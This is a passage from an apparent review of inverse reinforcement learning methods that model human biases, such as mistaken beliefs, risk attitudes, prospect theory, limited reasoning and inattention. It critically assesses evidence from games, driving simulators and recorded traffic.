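V is a smoothed maximum over the available actions. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which is a Boltzmann model with β = 1. T̂ can represent the illusion of control that Chan and colleagues simulated, as well as many other mistaken beliefs, such as a belief that the left button moves the craft right.

Reddy and colleagues infer T̂, what the player expects each action to do, from the player's choices, because recording what happens after each action would only show how the game actually behaves. They take a set of tasks with known rewards and search for a single T̂ and one Q-function per task that together make the observed actions as probable as possible. A penalty keeps each Q-function close to satisfying the first equation.

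This method can fail when there is only one task. If the player always heads for the same target, a T̂ under which every action leads straight there will fit any behaviour, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward. To avoid this, Reddy and colleagues use several tasks with different targets. In some experiments they also assume that the player expects only results that some available action could actually produce. For example, the player may have mixed up the buttons.

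They inferred unknown rewards only from simulated players, who moved around a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The observer first learned T̂, the players' beliefs about what the buttons did, from tasks with known rewards. It then inferred an unknown reward from new demonstrations and was scored by the return from acting on that inferred reward. The observer recovered the reward accurately when it used the learned T̂ but failed when it assumed that the players understood the buttons. Estimating the beliefs and the rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. As in other matching tests, the simulated players planned the way the method assumes.

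The experiment with people tested whether the inferred beliefs could help the players. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each person made 45 landings without help, five at each site.

The candidates for T̂ were 100 random versions of the game's physics, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered much more than the other six, so Reddy and colleagues searched over it separately. The players' actions made the most sense if the players believed the game ran more slowly than it did. At a lower speed the forces are weaker, and the same actions would have been closer to optimal.

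A computer then helped the players without being told where they wanted to land. When a player pressed a button, it calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game and took the action that came closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and switches between actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

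This is good evidence that the model is useful to people. Reddy and colleagues varied which condition came first, so practice is unlikely to explain the improvement. Some people therefore played with help before they had produced any data, and the computer helped them using a T̂ fitted to earlier participants. A later fit to each person's own landings gave the same T̂. The study included a version of the held-out-person test, and the inferred bias also applied to new players.

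The evidence that players held mistaken beliefs is weaker. A slower craft is easier for anyone to land, including a player who understands the physics but reacts late. Late reactions also do less harm in a slow game, so the fitting procedure would probably return a low speed for such a player too. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The study could have shown how much the inferred beliefs contributed by comparing this help with help that slowed the craft by the same amount without using them.

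The same recordings could have tested whether the model recovers a goal, because the twelve players made 540 landings without help and the experimenters knew the target of each one. They could have hidden the flags' position from an observer and had it infer the landing site, once with the real physics and once with the slower version. Reddy and colleagues report no such test. The computer's help depended only on where the player wanted the craft to be a moment later.

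### One policy for a whole game

A Boltzmann demonstrator makes a fresh random choice at every step, so its past mistakes don't help predict its next one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that knows the reward still predicts route B on the fifth day.

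Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person makes one random choice of a whole policy and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. People are more likely to draw better policies, but someone who draws a poor one will repeat the same mistakes. An observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action.

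The distribution also depends on a parameter α for how consistent people are, which Laidlaw and Dragan set to 0.2. Suppose a person regularly walks around an obstacle, and going left is as good as going right. The Boltzmann model always gives each side a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.2, the policy model gives the right side a probability of 0.86 after the person has gone right once and 0.95 after four times. With α = 1, which describes less consistent people, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.83.

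Laidlaw and Dragan's model differs from the bias models described so far because it doesn't specify the direction of the error. A myopic planner, for example, always undervalues distant rewards, whereas a person in this model may have any consistent error, and the observer learns which one during the game.

There are infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan have to approximate the distribution. They train a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy. The training favours policies that score well in the game and variety among them. They then draw 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network to predict the next action from all the actions so far. They don't use human play to train either network.

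The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, with games of about three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the game's reward and measured its average log loss on each player's next action. They compared it with three others:

- a Boltzmann model
- an optimal player trained by playing with itself
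- an imitation model, trained on separate recordings of people in the same kitchens

The Boltzmann model and the optimal player predicted no better than random guessing on any layout. The policy model predicted nearly as well as the imitation model, although it had data from only the current game.

Part of this large gap comes from how often people did nothing. A three-minute game had about 1,200 steps, nearly seven a second, and players chose "stay" on most of them. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those steps, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still worse than the policy and imitation models. A fairer baseline might add a constant preference for staying, like the side preference in Wilson and Collins's slot-machine example. That would correct one systematic error without requiring a distribution over policies.

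Laidlaw and Dragan also chose the Boltzmann model's β without fitting it to people. They used β = 10, the noisiest setting at which a simulated cook still scored well above zero. A β fitted to the players' actions could always have matched random guessing, because at β = 0 the model gives every action the same probability. The study therefore doesn't measure how much of the policy model's advantage would remain if β were fitted.

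Laidlaw and Dragan also replaced the policy distribution with one that contained no information about the reward, and let the observer update it in the same way. Over all actions, this model predicted about as well as the policy and imitation models, but it had mostly learned to predict that people would stay. It predicted poorly once the researchers removed the steps on which people stayed. A low log loss on the full recordings is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right reward, and log loss on the steps where people did something is much more informative.

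The study does not infer rewards from the players' behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan leave that to future work, but expect the better predictions to lead to better reward inference. They argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour alone. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because in Shah and colleagues' mazes the exact planner was the worst predictor of the optimal demonstrator's moves and still recovered almost all of the reward.

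A better reason to expect some improvement is that assuming a fixed policy would keep the error from growing with more data. At the fork from the earlier sections, an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 0.5 treats ten near choices as ten separate pieces of evidence, and its log loss reaches 4.95 if the far reward is really 4. If the observer instead assumes that the demonstrator chose a fixed policy once, with the same odds as a single Boltzmann choice, the other nine choices add nothing and the log loss stays at 0.97. This is still worse than the prior's 0.69, because the observer still assumes that the better policy was the more likely choice and so updates toward the wrong reward.

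Laidlaw and Dragan also tested whether the policy model helps a machine cooperate. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that machines trained only with copies of themselves tend to do badly with people. Laidlaw and Dragan trained one artificial cook with partners drawn from the policy model and another with Boltzmann partners, then tested both with an imitation of human players. The cook trained with the policy model's partners did better in all three kitchens. Earlier work had found that results with such imitations correlate well with results with people, so the test is encouraging, but it doesn't show directly that the policy model is useful to people.

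### Search in chess and reasoning about colours

Chess also has a goal. Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win and asked how much each group of players searched before moving. They trained a network on about 6 million moves from an online chess site to suggest plausible moves and judge positions. A search procedure then examined possible continuations one at a time, and they inferred how many it examined before stopping. For the rival model, which also used search, they instead fitted how strongly players relied on their first impression of a move.

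The model inferred more search for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time per player. It had no measure of skill other than the groups themselves, so this pattern supports the idea that the inferred amount measures something real. The rival model's parameter followed a similar but weaker pattern.

The limited-search model correctly predicted only about 50 more of the 12,040 test moves than the rival did. It beat a model that assumed the same amount of search for every player by about half a percentage point, and one that only imitated, without any search, by about two points. The experiment tests only prediction, because the limited-search model and the rival were both given the players' goals.

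The colour game from the previous section comes closer to testing whether a model can recover a human goal, because the models had to infer which colour the speaker meant. The model with a fitted depth of reasoning was slightly more accurate than the one with a fitted β under one grouping of the data, and slightly less accurate under the other. Neither difference is convincing, because with about 4,700 rounds in the test set, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

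Jacob and colleagues also had the models predict which colour the human listener picked, which may differ from the one the speaker meant. The better model again depended on the grouping. The fitted depth did better when they grouped players by skill (83.1% to 82.3%) and worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty (82.1% to 82.7%).

Inferring a goal is unusually easy in the colour game because the speaker is trying to reveal it and there are only three possibilities. Someone watching a driver or a chess player has to infer the goal from behaviour that wasn't meant to communicate it. The near tie in this game therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit in other settings, but no experiment in the study shows one with people.

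### Attitudes to money already won

Most reward inference assumes that people care only about the average amount they expect to earn. Suppose someone can take €50 for certain or a 40% chance of €150. The gamble is worth €60 on average, but many people would take the €50. An observer who assumed they cared only about the average would conclude that they valued the €150 prize at less than €125.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) separates the reward from the person's attitude to risk. It assumes that a person maximises the average of U(G), where G is the total reward over the task and U is a utility function. If U is a straight line, only the average of G matters. If U flattens as G grows, the person avoids risk.

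Under this model, the money someone has already won can change their next choice. With a square-root utility, a person who starts with nothing takes the €50, because its utility is √50, or about 7.1, while the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 · √150, or about 4.9. With €1,000 already won, the same person gambles, because the certain option has a utility of 32.40 and the gamble 32.54. Standard IRL models cannot capture this, because in them a decision depends only on the current state and the time remaining.

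To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a task with four levels and five moves. At each level, a participant could stay put for a small sum, try to climb for no pay, or take double that sum and risk falling. The participants knew all the probabilities and payments, and stated a choice for many combinations of level, which move they were on, and money already won.

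Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that changed with their winnings. Lazzati and Metelli treat this as support for their model, and it shows that many people's stated choices break the usual assumption. But some of the options are nearly equal in value. At the second-lowest level with two moves left, climbing yields an average of €106.67 from those moves, and taking the double payment yields €108. Nine of the questions were about this decision, with different amounts already won. A participant who was almost indifferent could easily have answered some of them differently by chance, so the count probably includes some inconsistency unrelated to winnings.

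The study also takes the payments as the reward and infers U from the choices, whereas reward recovery requires inferring the reward. Even U is ambiguous when there is only one task. Lazzati and Metelli ran their algorithm on one participant's answers from several starting points and got curves with similar shapes in different positions. They prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour equally well and still predict different choices in a new task. Observing optimal behaviour in every possible task of a given size would identify U, so more varied tasks can help, as they did for Reddy and colleagues.

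An attitude to risk need not be a mistake. Someone who takes the €50 may be doing what they want, in which case a machine acting for them should be cautious too. If they avoid the gamble only because they misjudge the odds, the machine should take the gamble. Lazzati and Metelli's model would describe both people with the same U, so we need a further assumption to determine which part of the behaviour to correct.

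### Recovering a known goal from play

Known goals can also serve as training examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses records of behaviour with known rewards to learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward, without a planner. It treats behaviour as evidence of people's goals, even when the behaviour is a poor attempt to achieve them. In principle, such a method could learn from any consistent error in the training data, including errors nobody has named.

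The colour game already contains a simple version of this idea. The model that took every description literally was a network trained to map words directly to the intended colour, and it came within one percentage point of the best model of the speaker's reasoning. This is weak evidence against modelling the reasoning, because the game left so little room for improvement, but it shows that a direct mapping should be included as a baseline.

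Other recent work still models human planning explicitly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for example, lets foresight vary from state to state. A single planning horizon could not represent a player who looks far ahead in one position and hardly at all in another.

To test whether any of these models recovers human goals better, an experimenter has to assign a goal, hide it from the observer and compare a bias model with fitted Boltzmann noise. The table lists the human experiments from this section and Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven people on a coloured grid. Two of the six experiments test recovery against a known target, and only one of those, the colour game, included a bias model, which showed no clear advantage.

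| Study | Players and game | Model of the player | Compared with | Measured | Claim tested | Known goal recovered from people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, 2018 | 12 people, Lunar Lander | Mistaken beliefs about physics | Playing without help | Landings and crashes | Usefulness | No |
| Ghosal and colleagues, 2022 | 7 people, coloured grid | Fitted β | β = 1 | Regret in displayed points | Reward recovery | Yes |
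| Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022 | Recorded pairs, Overcooked | One policy per game | Boltzmann, optimal and imitation models | Log loss on next action | Prediction | No |
| Jacob and colleagues, 2023 | Recorded pairs, colour game | Limited depth of reasoning | Fitted β | Intended colour identified | Goal recovery | Yes |
| Jacob and colleagues, 2023 | Online players, chess | Limited search | Search with fitted reliance on first impressions | Next move | Prediction | No |
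| Lazzati and Metelli, 2024 | 15 laboratory members, money task | Attitude to risk | Models that ignore past winnings | Whether choices change with winnings | Description of behaviour, a step towards prediction | No |

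## What happens when the demonstrators are drivers?

Unlike a game, driving has no set definition of winning. A driver who waits at a roundabout may care a lot about safety, expect the other car not to give way, or have misjudged the gap.

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to study such drivers. In a driving simulator, real people drive while the experimenter sets the task and controls the other cars. Recorded traffic shows people driving for their own reasons. Nobody knows their true rewards, so researchers usually report how well a model fits or reproduces the recorded movements. Other studies place simulated drivers in scenes copied from real traffic, so the road layout and the surrounding cars are real but the demonstrator is a program. Chan and colleagues' motorway merge was entirely simulated.

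### Caution in a driving simulator

A driver who follows another car closely takes the risk that it will brake. Suppose the car in front brakes with probability 0.3, and a close follower receives a penalty of 10 if it does and none if it doesn't. Hanging back carries a penalty of 4 either way. The average penalty for following closely is 3, so a driver who minimises the average penalty will do it, but a more cautious driver may hang back.

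Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, describe this caution with a coherent risk measure ρ. It turns an uncertain cost Z into one number and satisfies four conditions:

- If Z never costs more than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Adding a fixed cost a adds exactly a to the risk.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
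- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the close follower's outcomes includes all of the 0.3 probability of braking and 0.2 of the rest. The average cost over that half is 0.3 × 10 / 0.5 = 6, which is more than the cost of 4 for hanging back, so this driver hangs back. With α = 1, the average covers all outcomes and the driver is risk-neutral.

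Every coherent risk measure equals the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max over q in the set of Σ q(i) · Z(i)

This set is called the risk envelope. In the example, α = 0.5 lets each outcome count for up to twice its true probability, so braking can count as 0.6. The envelope can also represent ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour pays. No single belief about the second urn explains both preferences, but an envelope can, because the worst case is few red balls when red pays and few black balls when black pays.

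A risk-neutral driver would also hang back in the example if they wrongly believed that the leader brakes 60% of the time, or if they knew the true probability but found a near-collision twice as bad. A machine should correct only the mistaken belief, as with the people who took the certain €50 in the previous section, so it matters which explanation the observer infers.

Ten people drove using a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an erratic leader as closely as possible, staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds the leader carried on, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Singh and colleagues told participants about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to supply training data and another for test data.

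The model inferred a risk envelope and the weights of a cost function (a reward function with its sign reversed). It assumed that drivers plan over two of the leader's manoeuvres, or three seconds, with Boltzmann noise. The baseline assumed that drivers plan in the same way but minimise average cost, using the true probabilities.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars more accurately for all ten people, reducing the error by 2.6% to 22.0%, or 10.6% on average. An earlier version of the work, by Majumdar, Singh and others in 2017, used a simpler MATLAB game and planned for only one of the leader's manoeuvres at a time.

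The participant with the largest gain stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The inferred envelope gave braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85. When the cars came close, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that this person would brake, with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and gave more weight to movements that closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting.

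The model's extra parameters guarantee that it fits the training data at least as well as the baseline, because risk neutrality is a special case of the model. This guarantee does not extend to the test minute, so the experiment is good evidence that the model predicts further driving by the same person in the same task.

This result is weaker evidence that attitudes to risk produced the gain. The training minute contained about 40 manoeuvres, of which perhaps four were lane changes, so participants could easily have misjudged the probabilities. The baseline could not represent such a mistake. Comparison with a risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities, which would need only three extra numbers, would show how much the full envelope adds.

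The risk-sensitive model may also have done better because it could make its choices less noisy. The fitting procedure adjusts the cost weights and the envelope but not β, and the weights must add up to 1, so the risk-neutral model can't reduce noise by scaling up its costs. The risk-sensitive model can reduce it because an envelope can enlarge the differences between costs, as it did when it raised the cost of close following from 3 to 6. The reported error averages over every movement possible under the model, so less noise lowers the error whenever the predictions are roughly right. Some of the gain may therefore be the kind that Ghosal and colleagues obtained by fitting β.

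The sideways errors fit this suspicion. Singh and colleagues say the main risk came from the leader speeding up and slowing down, yet the error in sideways position also fell by an average of 11.0%. This is only weak evidence, because the sideways errors were small, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres.

### Different costs for the same driver

The two models disagreed about what some participants wanted. Singh and colleagues give the inferred weights for the participant who stayed far back and for another who often braked early:

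| What the driver dislikes | Stayed far back: risk-sensitive | Stayed far back: risk-neutral | Braked early: risk-sensitive | Braked early: risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Being too far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| A difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Abrupt changes in acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the driver who braked early, the risk-sensitive model inferred a weight on being too far behind that was 8.5 times the weight on being too close. The risk-neutral model inferred a ratio of only 1.2. A machine would follow other cars quite differently depending on which model's costs it adopted. Singh and colleagues use the weights to argue that changing the costs cannot replace a risk measure. For the driver who stayed far back, the weights were similar under both models, but the risk-sensitive model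 improved the predictions by about 22%.

The correct weights are unknown. Participants in the simulator were told to follow closely without colliding, but not how much extra distance was worth a given reduction in risk, so the inferred costs can't be scored against the goal they were given.

The driver who braked early also had a puzzling envelope, with a very low probability of the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities for the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues explain the early braking by this uncertainty about acceleration, but a driver who fears being left behind has little reason to brake. Perhaps the envelope and the cost weights partly compensated for each other.

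### Prospect theory at a yellow light

In 2020, Kwon and colleagues compared a noisily rational model with cumulative prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Prospect theory distorts both the outcomes and their probabilities:

v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −c · (−R)ᵇ for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Values of a and b below 1 compress large amounts, and c above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. With γ = 0.67, for example, a 5% chance counts as about 12% and a 95% chance as about 84%. Losses can have their own value of γ. Kwon and colleagues apply the Boltzmann formula to the distorted values, so their model contains both a systematic error and noise.

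Overweighting small probabilities can make a person both avoid an unlikely loss and gamble on an unlikely gain. Conditional value at risk depends only on the worst outcomes, so it can explain why the person avoids the loss but not why they take the gamble.

In the driving study, the researchers surveyed 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to answer.

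Most people chose to stop in every condition, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of red was 5%. A Boltzmann model can't favour the option with the lower expected reward, so it failed in the 5% case. Prospect theory predicted the shares of answers much better in that case and about as well as the Boltzmann model in the 95% case.

The survey question had two possible answers, so each condition gives the models only one number to match, the share of people who stopped. The prospect model has up to six adjustable parameters for this, and the Boltzmann model has one. Kwon and colleagues describe no separate test data for the survey and warn that the extra parameters could cause overfitting. In a follow-up with invented answers, their model also matched drivers who recklessly accelerated when the light was almost certain to turn red. Because the model can match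 either pattern, its match to the real answers gives it little support.

The reported significance levels don't settle this. A related survey about stacking cups had 50 respondents, but its statistical test had 29 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to the 30 sets of parameters the researchers drew when fitting each model. The test therefore seems to measure how consistently the fitting procedure favours prospect theory, not how likely the result is to hold for other people.

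The survey also counts only money as reward. Someone who dislikes running red lights would stop even if the expected fine for stopping were higher. A Boltzmann model that includes this dislike in the reward could explain the choice without distorting probabilities, so the survey cannot distinguish an unusual reward from a bias.

### A stronger test in mazes

Kwon and colleagues ran a better test of prediction with 17 people who played two maze games. Each game had two versions of the same maze with different rewards. Players could see both versions and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other, so the Boltzmann model also had a noise level fitted to that person.

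The moves people made in the test maze were more probable under prospect theory (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 17 people tried for a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 points on average, instead of taking a certain 2 points. With γ = 0.67 and no distortion of the points, the gamble feels worth about 2.9 points, so a person with that bias would take it. Fifteen people also avoided a route that was worth slightly more on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 10 points.

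The maze test shows that a bias model can predict a person's behaviour in a new task better than a fitted Boltzmann noise model. It does not test reward recovery, because both models received the points that the players saw.

In a study of usefulness, ten people built towers of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

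A robot that used prospect theory predicted this and reached for cups that its partner didn't want. The pair finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance than with the noisily rational robot (p < 0.05 for both). However, a robot that simply recorded which tower people usually build would have made the same prediction.

### Merging at a roundabout

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, had already applied prospect theory to recorded traffic. They used 67 encounters at one roundabout entrance from INTERACTION, a collection of traffic recordings. In each, a car waiting to enter had to go ahead of a car already in the roundabout or let it pass.

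The researchers first used ordinary IRL to infer a reward function from stretches of driving in which the driver did not have to decide whether to wait or go ahead. Its four features were speed, acceleration, abrupt changes in acceleration, and distance from the other car. They then calculated how good it would be to wait, to go ahead if the other car gave way, and to go ahead but have to brake because it did not. Finally, they held the reward fixed and fitted the parameters a and γ to the drivers' decisions.

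Because different combinations of reward and bias can explain the same driving, the method first infers the reward from situations where the bias should matter little, then attributes any behavior the reward doesn't explain to the bias. This assumes that drivers want the same things in both situations, and the recordings can't confirm that the first step found the right reward.

The prospect model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly. A simple rule that compares how soon each car would reach the crossing point predicted 81.82% correctly. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, 42 and 36 out of 44, or 63 and 54 out of 66. If Sun and colleagues scored whole encounters, the prospect model got three, six or nine more of them right than the simple rule did.

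A neural network's accuracy was 97% or 65%, depending on how the researchers split the data. They cut the encounters into 2,680 one-second pieces. When they shuffled the pieces, the network reached 97%, but it had usually seen other moments from the same encounters during training. When they held out whole encounters, accuracy fell to 65%. They describe no such split for the prospect model. That model had two bias parameters and four feature weights, so it had much less room to overfit than the network, but the comparison still isn't quite fair.

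The more important omission is a model with the same reward and the same estimated probabilities but no bias (a = 1 and γ = 1). The timing rule has no reward function, so the 14-point gain over it could come from the inferred reward rather than the distortion. The fitted a was 0.98, which leaves outcomes almost undistorted, so any contribution from prospect theory must come mostly from γ, which was 0.67.

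Sun and colleagues interpret this γ as the familiar human tendency to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. But they didn't measure how often drivers actually give way. They assumed that

P(other car gives way) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − t′))

where t and t′ are the seconds that the merging car and the other car need to reach the crossing point. If the merging car would get there three seconds earlier, the formula gives 95%, and γ = 0.67 turns this into about 84%. Drivers may be underestimating a true 95%. The true figure may also be close to 84%, in which case the drivers are right and γ is correcting the researchers' formula. Counting how often cars give way at each time difference would help to decide between these explanations.

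### Drivers who predict each other

At a merge, each driver's best move depends on what the other will do. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, model drivers who reason about each other to a limited depth. A level-0 driver seeks the best immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary. A level-1 driver assumes the other is at level 0 and plans a response, a level-2 driver assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. Drivers at level 1 and above choose with Boltzmann noise.

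The observer doesn't know a driver's level k. It starts with all levels equally likely and updates after each action:

P(k | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | k) · P(k | earlier actions)

It then adjusts both drivers' reward weights to make the recorded merges as probable as possible, averaging over the levels. The estimated levels depend on the weights, so the procedure repeats both steps until the weights settle.

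Tian and colleagues used 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION recordings for training and 15 for testing. They compared their model with one that fixes everyone's reasoning at a single step, and with a leader-follower model in which each driver knows the path the other will take. The models then had to reproduce the test merges:

| Model | Average distance from recorded paths | Share of yielding decisions reproduced |
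|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| One step of reasoning for everyone | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 0.60 |

The decision scores correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15 merges. The model with inferred levels got three more merges right than the one-step model, which gives a p-value of 0.25 even if it was right every time the two disagreed. The lower distance from the recorded paths is more encouraging, but Tian and colleagues report no margin of error for it.

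Extra flexibility could explain part of the gain. The model can assign a different level to each driver in each merge, so it was likely to fit the training merges better. Testing on new merges reduces this problem, but Tian and colleagues don't say how they chose the test drivers' levels. If they inferred the levels from the merges they were trying to reproduce, the model had information about the outcome. That information wouldn't guarantee a good score, since the leader-follower model used the other car's recorded path and did worst.

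The models inferred different rewards from the same traffic. In the model that inferred drivers' reasoning levels, merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort. In the model that assumed one step of reasoning for everyone, both groups seemed to care most about safety and comfort. The leader-follower model produced two different rewards for drivers already in the lane, depending on where the search started.

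Tian and colleagues find their model's result convincing because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But a driver who cares a great deal about safety may also keep going if confident that the merging car will yield. The difference would matter if a machine were driving on that person's behalf and the other car didn't yield. The machine should brake if the person had been relying on the other driver to yield, but it might continue if it used a reward that gives safety little weight.

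Tian and colleagues could compare inferred and true rewards only for simulated agents, in a driving scene and a version of Pac-Man. The inferred reward weights correlated strongly with the true ones. The researchers call the comparison with the other models a sanity check because the simulated agents reasoned exactly as their model assumed.

### What a driver fails to notice

A driver may also make a poor decision because they overlooked something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects in a scene and plans well for that simplified scene. The probability of noticing a set of objects C is

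P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

V(C) is how well the resulting plan works in the real scene, |C| is the number of objects in C, and H(C) is the driver's attentional bias. In a simple grid world, H(C) adds a weight for each noticed patch of ice, traffic cone or parked car. A negative weight for ice describes a driver who tends to ignore it.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50, then tried to recover the weights from their driving. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. In the simulation, a driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and also misses out on the 100 points for reaching the goal. If overlooking a parked car would cause a crash, even a driver with a weight of −50 will almost certainly notice it. That driver then behaves like one with a weight of +50, so the observer learns little about the bias.

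They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain inattention as an unusual preference. A simulated driver who tended to ignore ice made 100 trips through one layout. The IRL observer was given the rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars. It could fit the noise level, the discount factor, a rate of random moves and an extra reward for driving on ice.

Even the best fit matched the simulated driver poorly. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Fitting the noise level therefore did not make up for the missing bias, even when the reward could also be adjusted somewhat.

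The researchers looked for a layout where IRL would fail, so this example shows that it can fail but not how often it does. The observer also had to give both patches between cones the same extra reward. With a separate reward for each, it might have matched the driving better but inferred something even stranger about what the driver wanted.

### Simulated drivers in real scenes

The final experiment used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, including merging, yielding and changing lanes. The dataset includes the vehicles' positions but not the drivers' actions, which the method needs. The researchers therefore replaced one driver in each scene with an existing policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator. To simulate limited attention, they hid all but one of the other vehicles from the policy. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements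 and did not react to the simulated driver.

The researchers created 215 simulated drivers with different attentional biases. The biases depended on three features of another vehicle: its direction from the driver's car, the difference between the two cars' headings, and whether it was approaching. Each simulated driver produced eight trajectories per scene, for a total of 80 trajectories and about 12 minutes of driving. The method reliably recovered the weights of all three biases. In a separate test that varied the amount of driving from 1.5 to 75 minutes, the estimates improved little after about 12 minutes.

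The method assumed that the observer already knew the drivers' rewards, and recovered only what the drivers tended to notice. The researchers leave inferring attention and reward together to future work. They also used the same trained policy and model of attention to generate the driving and to interpret it, so this was another inverse crime. The recorded scenes show that the calculations are feasible in realistic traffic, but they provide no evidence that people's attention works this way.

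In the simulation, a driver chooses what to notice at the start of the nine-second trip and never revises that choice. A real driver may notice a car halfway through a merge and change plans. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call validation on human behaviour an important next step. In such a test, recordings of where drivers look could provide a separate check on the inferred attention, though not on the inferred reward.

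## What if a person's bias is not the one the designer coded?

At the fork in the first section, the observer that assumed a three-step horizon did well because the demonstrator had exactly that horizon. If the demonstrator instead sees the whole road and takes the near reward because R is 1, the Boltzmann observer with β = 5 assigns nearly all its probability to R = 1, and its log loss is about 0.001. The three-step observer treats the far reward as out of range, so it keeps its prior and has a log loss of 0.69.

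If R is 4, the far-sighted demonstrator almost always takes the far road. The observer that assumes a short horizon treats this as a random mistake, equally likely for either value of R, so it again gains no information about R. The log loss, averaged over both values of R and the demonstrator's occasional mistakes, is 0.19 for the Boltzmann observer and 0.69 for the short-horizon observer. The Boltzmann observer does better because it assumes only random errors, and this demonstrator has no systematic error.

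Besides discarding evidence, as in that example, the wrong bias model can cause a confident error. Suppose the far reward is known to be 4, but the near reward could be 1 or 0. The far-sighted demonstrator walks past the near reward. A Boltzmann observer predicts this in either case, so it keeps its prior. The three-step observer assumes that the demonstrator cannot have seen the far reward, so it attributes the choice to the near reward's value. Under its model, a demonstrator would pass up a reward of 1 only 0.7% of the time, but a reward of 0 half the time. It therefore assigns a probability of about 99% to the near reward being worthless. If that reward is worth 1, the log loss is 4.3, much worse than the prior's.

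### The right kind of bias with the wrong details

Chan and colleagues tested two milder mistakes in 2021. In one test, the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. For example, it correctly assumed that the demonstrator overestimated its control over events, but was wrong about how much. In many cases, this observer still inferred the reward much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

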